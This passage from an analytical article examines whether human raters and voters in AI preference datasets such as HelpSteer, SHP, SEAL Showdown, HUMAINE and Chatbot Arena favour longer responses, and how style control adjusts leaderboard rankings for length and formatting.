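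Voters may also reward effort. Someone who writes six careful paragraphs has visibly spent time on a stranger's problem, and an upvote is an easy way to thank them. Voters could appreciate that effort even if two paragraphs would have answered the question, so this is different from a preference for useful content. It also differs from a preference for length itself, since it should disappear if voters knew that the text had taken no effort to write. If effort is an important reason why longer answers get more votes, a chatbot trained on those votes would learn to write at length even though doing so takes it almost no effort.

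Finally, Lambert suggests that length itself may sway people who don't read closely. Voters don't reliably catch errors, and Stanford NLP warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

Some evidence suggests that voters respond to more than length. Stanford NLP's documentation says that a model trained on one subreddit's preferences predicts poorly on an unrelated one, such as cooking to cars. If voters everywhere mainly rewarded length, the model should transfer well, because recognizing the longer comment requires no knowledge of the topic. The documentation doesn't report how much accuracy falls, so length could still explain whatever does transfer.

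Stanford NLP's preference model, trained on SHP and the helpful part of HH-RLHF, also picked the shorter reply in the example that accompanies it. Someone has received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 and asks what to do with them. The shorter reply is "Lime marmalade lol", and the other suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities.

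## Does data collected by commercial vendors show the same preference?

Some commercial data shows this preference, but the results vary widely. Raters whom Scale AI recruited for NVIDIA gave somewhat higher helpfulness scores to longer responses in 2023, but barely favored them in 2024. Users of Scale AI's own chat product usually preferred the longer of two responses when the difference in length was very large. Participants in another vendor's study showed no preference for wordier responses.

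Commercial vendors recruit people to judge responses and sell the results to AI developers. Most of what is known about their data comes from interested parties, either the vendors themselves or NVIDIA, which paid for the data it describes. NVIDIA has published its datasets, so outsiders can at least check its figures.

### HelpSteer: verbosity as a separate rating

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA worried that a model trained on simple preferences could learn to value length over substance, so they asked raters to score verbosity separately from helpfulness. Scale AI supplied about 200 raters in the United States, who first took a training course and a test. The raters scored each response on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final dataset has 37,120 rated responses.

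Raters scored verbosity relative to what the prompt called for, so two responses of the same length could get different scores. A plain "yes" to a yes-or-no question counted as succinct, but a "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation counted as verbose. A high verbosity score could reflect either repetition or useful detail. The helpfulness scale did not mention length.

Verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26, so verbosity alone accounted for less than 7% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Correctness, with a correlation of 0.85, accounted for almost 73%. In a regression, the four scores other than helpfulness together accounted for 73.0%, so verbosity added almost nothing beyond correctness. But raters were told to consider completeness when scoring correctness, so the correctness score may already include some of the benefit of a longer response.

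*RLHF Workflow* (Dong et al.) reports mean lengths for preference pairs made from these ratings. Chosen responses average 116.4 tokens, about 30% longer than the rejected ones, which average 89.3. In HH-RLHF, the difference is 12%. One NVIDIA model wrote all the responses, so the gap can't be due to a stronger model writing longer responses.

### Why did the correlation fall in HelpSteer2?

For the next release, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, again used Scale AI and the same five scores. The relationship between length and helpfulness was much weaker:

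| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of verbosity with helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of length in characters with helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mean verbosity score | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Mean response length in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Raters per response | 1 | At least 3 |

If length and helpfulness were normally distributed, these correlations would mean that the longer of two randomly chosen responses is more helpful about 56% of the time in HelpSteer and 53% in HelpSteer2. These rates are rough estimates, because the correlations mix responses to different prompts and the helpfulness scores often tie.

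Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 raters less. But the raters were also judging different material. Many HelpSteer prompts asked for work on a supplied document, such as a summary, while most HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. HelpSteer2 responses were three times as long and came from several models and some human writers. In OpenAI's news summaries, extra length seemed to matter more when summaries were short. The same pattern could explain the weaker correlation in HelpSteer2 even if raters' tastes had not changed.

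NVIDIA also removed about 10% of the HelpSteer2 samples because raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. If length influences raters mainly when quality is hard to judge, this filter may have removed some of the effect of length.

### Did NVIDIA tell raters not to reward length?

NVIDIA kept the rating scales almost unchanged in HelpSteer2, but one example in the guidelines favoured brevity. The question was whether a paragraph about a song contained any religious comments. The answer "No" and a full sentence with the same meaning both got 4 for correctness, but "No" got 4 for helpfulness and the full sentence got 3.

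After scoring two responses, the same raters chose the better one and explained why. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) published these choices a few months after the ratings. For this second task, raters were explicitly told to penalize unnecessary verbosity and irrelevant information, and to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. These rules had low priority because verbosity fell under clarity, which ranked below following the prompt, correctness and formatting.

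The rules targeted padding rather than length. One example in the guidelines compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one about 250 words long and the other about 120. According to the guidelines, the longer one is slightly better because of its style, formatting and additional facts.

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was lower in a project that told raters to penalize padding, but the instructions may not have caused the difference. They applied to raters' choices between responses, not to their helpfulness scores, and the prompts, responses and number of raters had also changed. A proper test would give two groups of raters the same responses and tell only one group to penalize padding.

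### Reward models still favoured longer answers

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 new comparisons, using guidelines that built on the earlier ones. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and coding prompts in English, and the company Translated managed those for 13 other languages. The dataset contains preferences rather than separate scores for verbosity and helpfulness, so the correlation between the two can't be compared with that in the earlier releases.

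The researchers instead tested how length affected reward models trained on the data. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in concise and verbose versions. When both answers were concise, the reward model trained on the English data preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when only the incorrect answer was verbose. For the reward model trained on the multilingual data, the rate fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

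The benchmark's easy and hard subsets show a similar pattern for several datasets. In the easy subset, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the hard subset the incorrect answer is:

| Training data | Correct choices, easy subset | Correct choices, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.0% | 64.5% |
| HelpSteer3, English | 92.1% | 71.1% |
| HelpSteer3, coding only | 94.0% | 52.2% |
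| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference was thus sensitive to style, although length had little correlation with helpfulness in the same project's ratings. Part of this sensitivity may come from the chat model the researchers started from. But they built all these reward models on that same chat model, so the differences between them must have come largely from the training data.

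The rating instructions may explain the coding result. Raters had to check whether the code contained enough comments, which make it longer but don't affect whether it runs correctly. The multilingual result is harder to explain because the vendor, languages, prompts and amount of data all differed from those of the English part.

NVIDIA's experiments also show that the training method can determine whether responses become longer. Wang and colleagues started with a model whose responses averaged 1,729 characters. DPO on the HelpSteer2 preferences shortened them to about 1,500. Training against a reward model built from the same preferences lengthened them to 1,843 characters with PPO and 2,200 with REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Guidelines that discourage padding therefore don't guarantee that a model will write shorter responses after RLHF.

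### SEAL Showdown: comparisons inside a chat product

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking of language models based on choices that people make during ordinary conversations. Users of the company's chat application pick a model and talk to it. From time to time, the application offers a comparison, which they can skip before seeing any responses. If they accept, the application shows responses to the same message from their current model and another model side by side, without naming either model. The user picks one response, or marks both as good or both as bad, and the conversation continues from the winning response.

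Length had a large effect when the difference was extreme. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Assuming the side of the screen a response appeared on had no effect, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer response won about 77% of the comparisons with a winner.

But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, and responses that differ so much in length may also differ greatly in content. A more ordinary difference in length could have only a small effect. If the log-odds of winning rose in proportion to the difference in tokens, a response that was 500 tokens longer would win about 57% of comparisons, excluding ties, and one that was 100 tokens longer would win less than 52%. These percentages are illustrative estimates, not Scale AI's measurements.

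To rank the models, Scale AI adds style to the Bradley-Terry model, much as Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, does with its style control:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁ · (difference in tokens) + γ₂ · (difference in formatting) + γ₃ · (difference in loading time)

The symbols mean the same as in the regression for OpenAI's summaries, with a separate γ for each feature of style. Formatting is the number of Markdown elements, such as headings, lists and bold text. This regression also includes a constant and a term for any advantage of the model that the user was already talking to. The earlier regression used the ratio of lengths, whereas in this one 100 extra tokens count the same in a short response as in a long one.

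After these adjustments, users still tended to prefer longer and more heavily formatted responses. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest responses on average, and controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate waiting with more careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may omit another relevant factor. The length coefficient may also reflect omitted factors, as was the case with OpenAI's summaries.

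### HUMAINE: no advantage for wordier responses

Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, reports a different result in its own data. In the HUMAINE study, people in the United Kingdom and the United States talk to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and pick a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data through June 2026, with 50,769 votes for a winner and 23,707 participants.

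Prolific estimated that being more verbose by one standard deviation multiplied a side's odds of winning by 0.94, or by 0.96 after controlling for each model's overall strength. In an otherwise even contest, the more verbose side would therefore win about 48% or 49% of the time. An advantage of the same size in achieving the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.49, or by 1.28 after the control.

Prolific also reports that the wordier answer won only about 15% of contests. Most pairs probably had similar verbosity scores, so neither answer counted as wordier. If the less wordy answer had won the other 85%, verbosity would have a much larger negative effect than Prolific reports.

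The HUMAINE results don't directly contradict those from SEAL Showdown. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, scored the verbosity of the HUMAINE conversations, whereas Scale AI counted tokens. Such a judge may not rate a long response as verbose if it is full of relevant information. Verbosity scores had almost no correlation with how well the answer achieved the user's goal (−0.02). The HUMAINE result is therefore better evidence against a preference for padding than against a preference for longer responses.

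Participants' comments support this distinction. They praised some models for being thorough but also complained about walls of text from the same models. Prolific concludes that long answers win when they are more complete, and that length gives no advantage by itself. Comparing token counts in winning and losing responses would show whether completeness still made winners longer on average.

### Most vendor data is unpublished

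Outsiders can't check the SEAL Showdown or HUMAINE results. Scale AI says it won't share the preference data behind its rankings because developers could tailor their models to it. Prolific withholds its conversations for a similar reason. NVIDIA's datasets are open, but they may not resemble the data that leading labs buy.

Those laboratories publish very little about the preference data they buy. Wang and colleagues note that Meta disclosed using more than a million comparisons to train Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, but gave few details about them. NVIDIA's two published sets contain about 49,600 comparisons in total, less than 5% of Meta's total. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, to judge responses.

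The unpublished data could show a stronger or weaker length preference. A laboratory might tell its raters to penalize padding, as NVIDIA did, or ask for thorough explanations, which favour longer responses. It might also discard pairs in which the preferred response is much longer. Developers could show how common the preference is in their data, without releasing any of the text, by reporting mean lengths and how often the longer response wins.

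## What did style control reveal about votes in Chatbot Arena?

Style control revealed that length was far more closely tied to winning than headings, lists or bold text, and that some models owed part of their rank to the length and formatting of their responses. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare the responses of two chatbots. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which estimates how the models would rank if their responses were equally long and similarly formatted. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell in the adjusted ranking, and Anthropic's Claude models rose. The adjustment can't show whether voters liked length itself or the extra content in longer responses.

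### Blind votes on the voter's own question

A visitor enters a prompt, reads two responses from unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote, and according to Contrary Research it ignores votes cast after the names appear. Some visitors ask the models who they are before voting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for such conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

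*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the platform, reports that the site collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024, about twelve times the number of comparisons in WebGPT. About 77% of the conversations were in English. The site paired models of similar strength more often because the results of those comparisons were the least certain. When two models are close in strength, even a mild preference for longer responses can decide which one ranks higher.

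The voters work under different conditions from most of the raters in the earlier datasets. They judge answers to their own questions, without training or guidelines. Unlike Reddit users, they can't be influenced by other people's votes, because only one person votes on each pair of text responses.

### Adding style to the regression

Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, applied here to whole models rather than to single responses. Each model has one score, β, and

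log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)

Chatbot Arena's operators estimate models' scores using a logistic regression with one variable per model. For each vote, the variable is +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Because the regression includes only the models' identities, a model's score reflects any advantage it gains from writing longer responses, as well as from its knowledge and accuracy.

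LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post in which the research group behind the site introduced style control, adds four variables to this regression:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z's are the differences between the two responses in length, headings, bold text and lists. The γ's are their coefficients, as in the regressions for OpenAI's summaries and SEAL Showdown. The new β's form the style-controlled ranking.

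The method can separate the effect of length from the effect of which model wrote the response, because a model's responses vary in length from one prompt to the next. Suppose models A and B compete in 1,000 battles. In 500 of them, A's response is much longer, and A wins 60%. In the other 500, the responses are equally long, and each model wins half. The ordinary ranking would put A ahead, because it won 55% overall. But the same two models competed in every battle, so their identities can't explain why A did better when its response was longer. The regression attributes that difference to length and gives the two models equal scores.

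### Measuring length as a proportion

For length, LMSYS starts from the difference in tokens divided by their sum:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS explains the choice with two pairs of responses, one with 500 and 520 tokens and the other with 20 and 40. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but the formula gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for the first and 20/60, or about 0.33, for the second. The second difference therefore counts 17 times as much. This matches what a reader would see, since 20 extra tokens would hardly be noticeable in a long answer but would be when they make one answer twice as long as the other.

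A response that is twice as long as the other always gets 0.33, and one that is ten times as long gets 0.82. The value never exceeds 1. For moderate differences, it is close to half the logarithm of the length ratio. OpenAI used that logarithm as the variable for its summaries, so the two regressions treat most pairs similarly. SEAL Showdown and length-controlled AlpacaEval instead use the difference in tokens, although AlpacaEval limits the influence of extreme differences.

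LMSYS applies the same formula to formatting, where it works less well. A response with one heading gets a value of 1 against a response with none, and so does a response with twenty. If voters respond to the amount of formatting, this coding may understate how much formatting matters.

Finally, LMSYS normalizes each variable. LMSYS doesn't define the term in its post, but *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which adapts the method to a French arena, describes the original as standardizing relative differences. A coefficient therefore gives the change in the log-odds of winning when a relative difference grows by one standard deviation.

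### Length outweighed formatting

LMSYS ran the regression with length alone, with formatting alone and with both. The first three columns below show the coefficients. The fourth comes from an extended version that the site's researchers published in April 2025.

| Style variable | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Both, plus emoji and tone (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
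| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headings | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

When the regression includes both length and formatting, the coefficient for length is eight times the one for lists, the next largest. LMSYS calls length the dominant style factor and the effects of formatting second-order.

Adding formatting variables to the regression reduces the length coefficient by only 7%, but adding length reduces the list coefficient by 72%. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the list coefficient includes part of the association between length and winning.

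In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced a version of style control called sentiment control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They counted emojis and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each response on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Voters tended to favour a positive tone over a neutral one. In the adjusted ranking, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose.

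However, tone explained little of the advantage of long responses. The length coefficient was 0.2381, close to the previous year's and about eight times the 0.0290 for headings. The comparison across years is rough, because the models had changed and a standard deviation in length may not have been the same size.

### How often does the longer response win?

A coefficient of 0.249 means that a length advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, the one with that advantage wins about 56% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, the advantage equals about 43 points. The 2025 coefficient multiplies the odds by almost the same amount, 1.27.

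These figures don't give the effect of doubling a response's length, because LMSYS doesn't report the standard deviation. A response twice as long as its rival would win about 60% of the time if the standard deviation were 0.2 on the proportional scale, and about 55% if it were 0.4.

LMSYS doesn't report how often the longer response wins either, but the length-only coefficient allows a rough estimate. If the standardized length differences are normally distributed, the longer response would win about 55% of battles between equally strong models. The raw rate also includes battles between unequal models, so it would be higher if stronger models tend to write longer responses.

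In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 usable votes from a public set of 140,000 Arena votes. He predicted the winner from 11 features of style, and word count was by far the best predictor. But in battles between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other, its coefficient was only 0.14, 76% below the 0.58 he compares it with. Much of the apparent advantage of long responses in the pooled votes therefore probably came from strong models that also wrote at length.

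Liu's results also suggest an upper limit on how often the longer response wins. Given one random win and one random loss, his regression ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time. If a rule always picked the longer response, its score on this measure would be exactly the rate at which longer responses win. A regression that uses word count and ten other features should do at least about as well as that rule, so the rate is unlikely to be much above 66%. A plausible range is 55% to 66%, which includes the rates for WebGPT and Stack Exchange. Comparing the token counts of the winning and losing responses in the public votes would give the exact figure.

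Liu goes further and argues that formatting decides contests between the best models, which makes the top of the leaderboard a "beauty pageant". He selected battles between models with similar overall win rates and found that style predicted the winner somewhat better than those win rates did. But win rates that similar could hardly have predicted much, and style was also a weak predictor, ranking a random win above a random loss only 58.5% of the time.

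Voters sometimes chose the shorter response, and *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used such votes to test five existing reward models. From the same 140,000 votes, it took 1,000 English pairs in which voters rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. The reward models agreed with the voters in only 33% of these pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They evidently favoured longer responses, but may not have done so more than voters in general. The test leaves out every pair in which voters chose the longer response, so even a perfect model of the average voter could do poorly on it.

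### Which models rose and fell?

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with what users reported from experience. Style control moved both in the expected direction. The table shows the five models that LMSYS singled out, first for all prompts and then for hard prompts, a category that covers about a third of the total:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled | Hard prompts, before and after both |
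|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |

LMSYS writes that Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, rose substantially, but its overall rank is 6 both before and after the full adjustment. This is probably because models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate. Llama was level with GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini before the adjustment and well ahead of both afterwards.

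Length had by far the largest coefficient, but controlling for formatting changed some models' ranks more. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it eight. A coefficient measures how strongly a style feature is associated with winning across all votes, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. Opus may have written responses of fairly ordinary length with unusually little formatting.

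With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini fell seven places on these prompts, compared with five overall. Claude 3 Opus rose seven places on them, whether LMSYS controlled for length, formatting or both. One possible reason is that style hides a lack of substance more easily when the question is difficult, but LMSYS doesn't test this.

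### When did style control become the default?

Style control began as an option beside the ordinary ranking, but it appears to have become the default by August 2025. On 26 August, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) announced that it would be "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry" for chatbots that search the web, which suggests that the ordinary method was not already the default. The changelog starts in July 2025 and doesn't record a switch to style control in the text ranking, so that switch probably came earlier.

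Arena made the exception because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on search-based chatbots, had found a length coefficient of 0.334 and concluded that users preferred longer responses. That is larger than the 0.249 for ordinary chat, but the two figures are comparable only if both studies scaled length the same way.

In May 2026 Arena extended the same technique to problems other than style. It had started turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons and noticed that voters favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a variable for each factor to the regression. Neither factor plausibly makes a response better, so removing their influence is easier to justify than removing the influence of length.

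### What the adjustment may wrongly remove

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. As in the regression for OpenAI's summaries, the length coefficient also includes the effect of anything that makes responses both longer and better.

LMSYS gives the example of responses that work through a problem step by step. Suppose that these responses are more often correct, and that voters care only about correctness. Because the responses are also longer, the regression gives length a positive coefficient even though voters are indifferent to it. Style control then lowers the score of a model that usually shows its reasoning, although the extra text helped it get the answers right.

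The adjustment can also be too small. It uses one length coefficient for all responses, so 200 tokens of useful explanation and 200 tokens of repetition lower a model's score by the same amount. If voters reward explanation and dislike repetition, the coefficient reflects a mixture of the two, and a model that pads its responses may be penalized less than it should be.

LMSYS planned randomized trials to address this. Chen and colleagues still described their own analysis as observational the following year.

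### A French arena puts the adjusted ranking to the test

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with Compar:IA, a blind arena run by the French government, using 127,092 votes in French. They compared three versions of its ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. For the 38 models that appeared in both, the rank correlations were:

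| Compar:IA ranking | Correlation with the Epoch index |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.717 |
| Controlled for formatting | 0.703 |
| Controlled for formatting, length and language | 0.635 |

The adjustments brought the ranking no closer to measured ability. The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers found no clear improvement on six narrower benchmarks either. This is evidence against assuming that a style-controlled ranking measures substance, but it isn't conclusive, because benchmarks mostly test mathematics, science and programming, while visitors to a public arena ask about many other things. The Epoch comparison also omits some of the models that moved most, such as GPT-5.3, which style control lifted from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026.

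The French votes also show that how important length seems depends on what else is in the regression. When the researchers controlled only for formatting and length, length had the largest coefficient, as it did in Chatbot Arena. That coefficient shrank when they added measures of language, some of which overlap with length. An advantage of one standard deviation in length then raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for a more varied vocabulary.

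Among shorter answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. OpenAI's news summaries showed a similar pattern. Part of the contrast may arise because the researchers measured the difference in tokens rather than the proportional difference. A hundred extra tokens double the length of a 100-token answer but add a tenth to a 1,000-token one. This is a reason to prefer LMSYS's proportional formula to a plain count.

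### Do voters differ in their taste for length?

Arena voters probably differ in their preferences for length and style, but the Arena studies don't establish this. The best evidence that voters differ at all comes from *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), which ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

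Much of the disagreement could be noise. The users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, while the 20 models in the data can form 190 different pairs. With so few votes, one or two lucky wins can change a model's ranking a lot, and the Bradley-Terry model can't give a finite score to a model that won every time a user saw it. The average correlation rose to 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and change it gradually. Users also asked about different subjects, so they might rank models differently even if their tastes were identical.

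None of this measures taste for length. A researcher could estimate a separate length coefficient for each user, but with 59 votes its standard error would be about 0.26, slightly more than the coefficient of 0.249 for voters as a whole, so a user with average taste could easily appear to dislike long responses. Measuring how much taste varies between users would take many more votes per person, or a regression that pools all users and estimates how much their coefficients differ. The French votes can't be used for this because Compar:IA releases them without user identifiers.

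## How independent are these datasets, and is the preference equally strong in each?

The main human datasets come from different people, websites and writers, so a quirk in one group of raters can't explain why raters preferred longer responses in most of the datasets. The strength of the preference varies. In filtered comparisons from Reddit, the chosen comments are on average almost twice as long as the rejected ones, while in PKU-SafeRLHF the chosen responses are slightly shorter. A widely cited survey found that chosen responses were generally longer across 14 datasets, but only four of those are clearly separate collections of human judgments.

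### The datasets side by side

| Dataset and year | Raters | Writers of the responses | Instructions | Length preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries, 2020 | Contractors | OpenAI models | Six criteria, with conciseness fifth | Longer won 54–57% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Hired raters | OpenAI models | Choose the better answer | Longer won 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange, analysed 2023 | Site users | Site users | None | Longer won 59.6% |
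| Chatbot Arena, analysed 2024–26 | Visitors | Many chatbots | None | Longer won roughly 55–66% (estimate) |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models | Judge helpfulness or harmlessness | Chosen 12% longer |
| HelpSteer, 2023 | Scale AI raters | One NVIDIA model | Score five qualities, including verbosity | Chosen 30% longer |
| SHP, 2023 | Reddit users | Reddit users | None | Chosen 95% longer (filtered pairs) |
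| PKU-SafeRLHF, 2023 | Human raters | Open-source chatbots | Judge helpfulness and safety | Chosen 6% shorter |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Scale AI raters | Several models and some people | As in HelpSteer, with one example favouring brevity | Correlation of length with helpfulness 0.08 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Users of a chat product | Many chatbots | None on length | Longer won 77% when 2,000 tokens longer |
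| HUMAINE, 2026 | Recruited participants | Many chatbots | None on length | Odds of winning × 0.94 per standard deviation of verbosity |

Only figures on the same measure can be compared directly. The first three longer-wins rates are close together: the odds that the longer response won range from about 1.2 to 1.5. The gaps in mean length vary much more, but they also depend on how much the two responses in a pair differ. If the longer response wins with probability p whatever the lengths, and longer responses average k times the length of shorter ones, then

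mean length of chosen / mean length of rejected = (pk + 1 − p) / ((1 − p)k + p)

Suppose raters choose the longer response in 60% of pairs. Chosen responses are then 8% longer than rejected ones on average if the longer response in each pair is 1.5 times the length of the shorter one, and 27% longer if it is 4 times the length. The difference between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer therefore doesn't prove that NVIDIA's raters cared more about length than Anthropic's did.

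SHP is harder to explain this way. However large k becomes, the ratio can't exceed p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p is 60%. For SHP's gap to be 95%, the longer comment must have won at least 66% of the filtered pairs, unless it won more often when the two comments differed most in length. Either way, length and votes were more closely linked in SHP than in a dataset where the longer response wins 60% of the time regardless of how much the lengths differ.

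The length gap in HH-RLHF may be small partly because the two responses in each pair are often alike. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared embeddings of the paired responses in several datasets. They found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from one family of models, than in UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several. Chosen responses in UltraFeedback are 32% longer than rejected ones, according to the averages that Dong and colleagues report. This fits the explanation, but responses with similar meanings can differ in length, and GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback but not HH-RLHF.

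Inconsistent raters can also make a preference look weaker. If the longer response wins 60% of the time in a dataset, flipping 30% of the labels at random would lower that rate to 54%. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, the reward models still kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The noise mostly made their predictions less confident. Confidence fell faster with HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than with the other two datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with.

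### Are there really 14 separate datasets?

The survey comes from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, a paper that also circulates as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They compared the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 datasets from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Chosen responses were generally longer, and the paper attributes this to human labelling. But its own appendix describes a much more mixed collection:

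| Type of dataset | Names used in the paper |
|---|---|
| Separate human collections | SHP, WebgptCom, Helpsteer, Lmsys |
| Labelled, or apparently labelled, by a model | Ultrafeedback, Argilla, Policy1.4b, ElixLatent |
| Merged from other datasets | PreMix, Combined |
| Source of the labels not given | Preference 700K, Prometheus2 |
| Chosen responses replaced with GPT-4 text | AnthropicHH |
| Answers by people and by ChatGPT, without preference labels | HC3 |

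The sorting relies partly on the links in the appendix, because two of the descriptions are wrong. The entry for Lmsys links to 55,000 Arena votes but describes Policy1.4b, and the entry for Policy1.4b describes Prometheus2.

The AnthropicHH set can't be used to measure what Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred, because its creators replaced the chosen responses with new ones from GPT-4. Any difference in length therefore depends on how much GPT-4 writes compared with Anthropic's early models. HC3 was built to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of human experts, and Hu and colleagues don't explain which they counted as chosen. Ultrafeedback and Argilla are two cleaned versions of the same data, so the same GPT-4 judgments are counted twice.

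Merging datasets can count the same judgments more than once, and it can also hide exceptions. Dong and colleagues list average lengths for ten datasets, and in four of them the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones on average. If all ten were pooled, the chosen responses would be 35 tokens longer on average. UltraFeedback alone supplies 40% of the pairs and would account for more than three quarters of that gap.

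That leaves four separate human collections: Reddit votes, WebGPT, HelpSteer and the Arena votes. Longer responses tend to win in all four, so the paper's claim about human labels holds for them. But four collections are weaker support for a general rule than 14 would be, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which isn't listed as a separate dataset, is an exception to that rule.

### What could make the datasets agree?

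Some of the same people may have rated responses for more than one dataset. Scale AI supplied raters for both OpenAI's summaries and HelpSteer, although the published descriptions don't show whether anyone worked on both. Shared raters can't fully explain the preference for longer responses, because no vendor recruited the voters on Reddit, Stack Exchange or Chatbot Arena. French-speaking voters on Compar:IA also tended to favour longer responses.

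Similar guidelines are a less likely cause of the preference for longer responses, since forum voters and Arena visitors had none. The guidelines that did address length, such as those for OpenAI's summarization project and HelpSteer2, favoured brevity at least slightly, so they may have weakened the preference in those projects but are unlikely to have created it.

The responses in different datasets may also resemble each other. Chatbots learn from overlapping collections of web text, and a model's more careful answers may tend to be longer. Raters at different companies would then see the same link between length and care, even if they had nothing else in common. But this can't explain the votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers.

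A real link between length and quality is much harder to rule out. It would make longer responses win regardless of who hired the judges or wrote the text, and so would a shared human taste for long text. Collecting more datasets can't separate these two explanations, because longer responses would win in the next dataset under either one. The existing datasets are therefore independent enough to show that the length preference is widespread, but their agreement is little help in estimating how much of it is bias.

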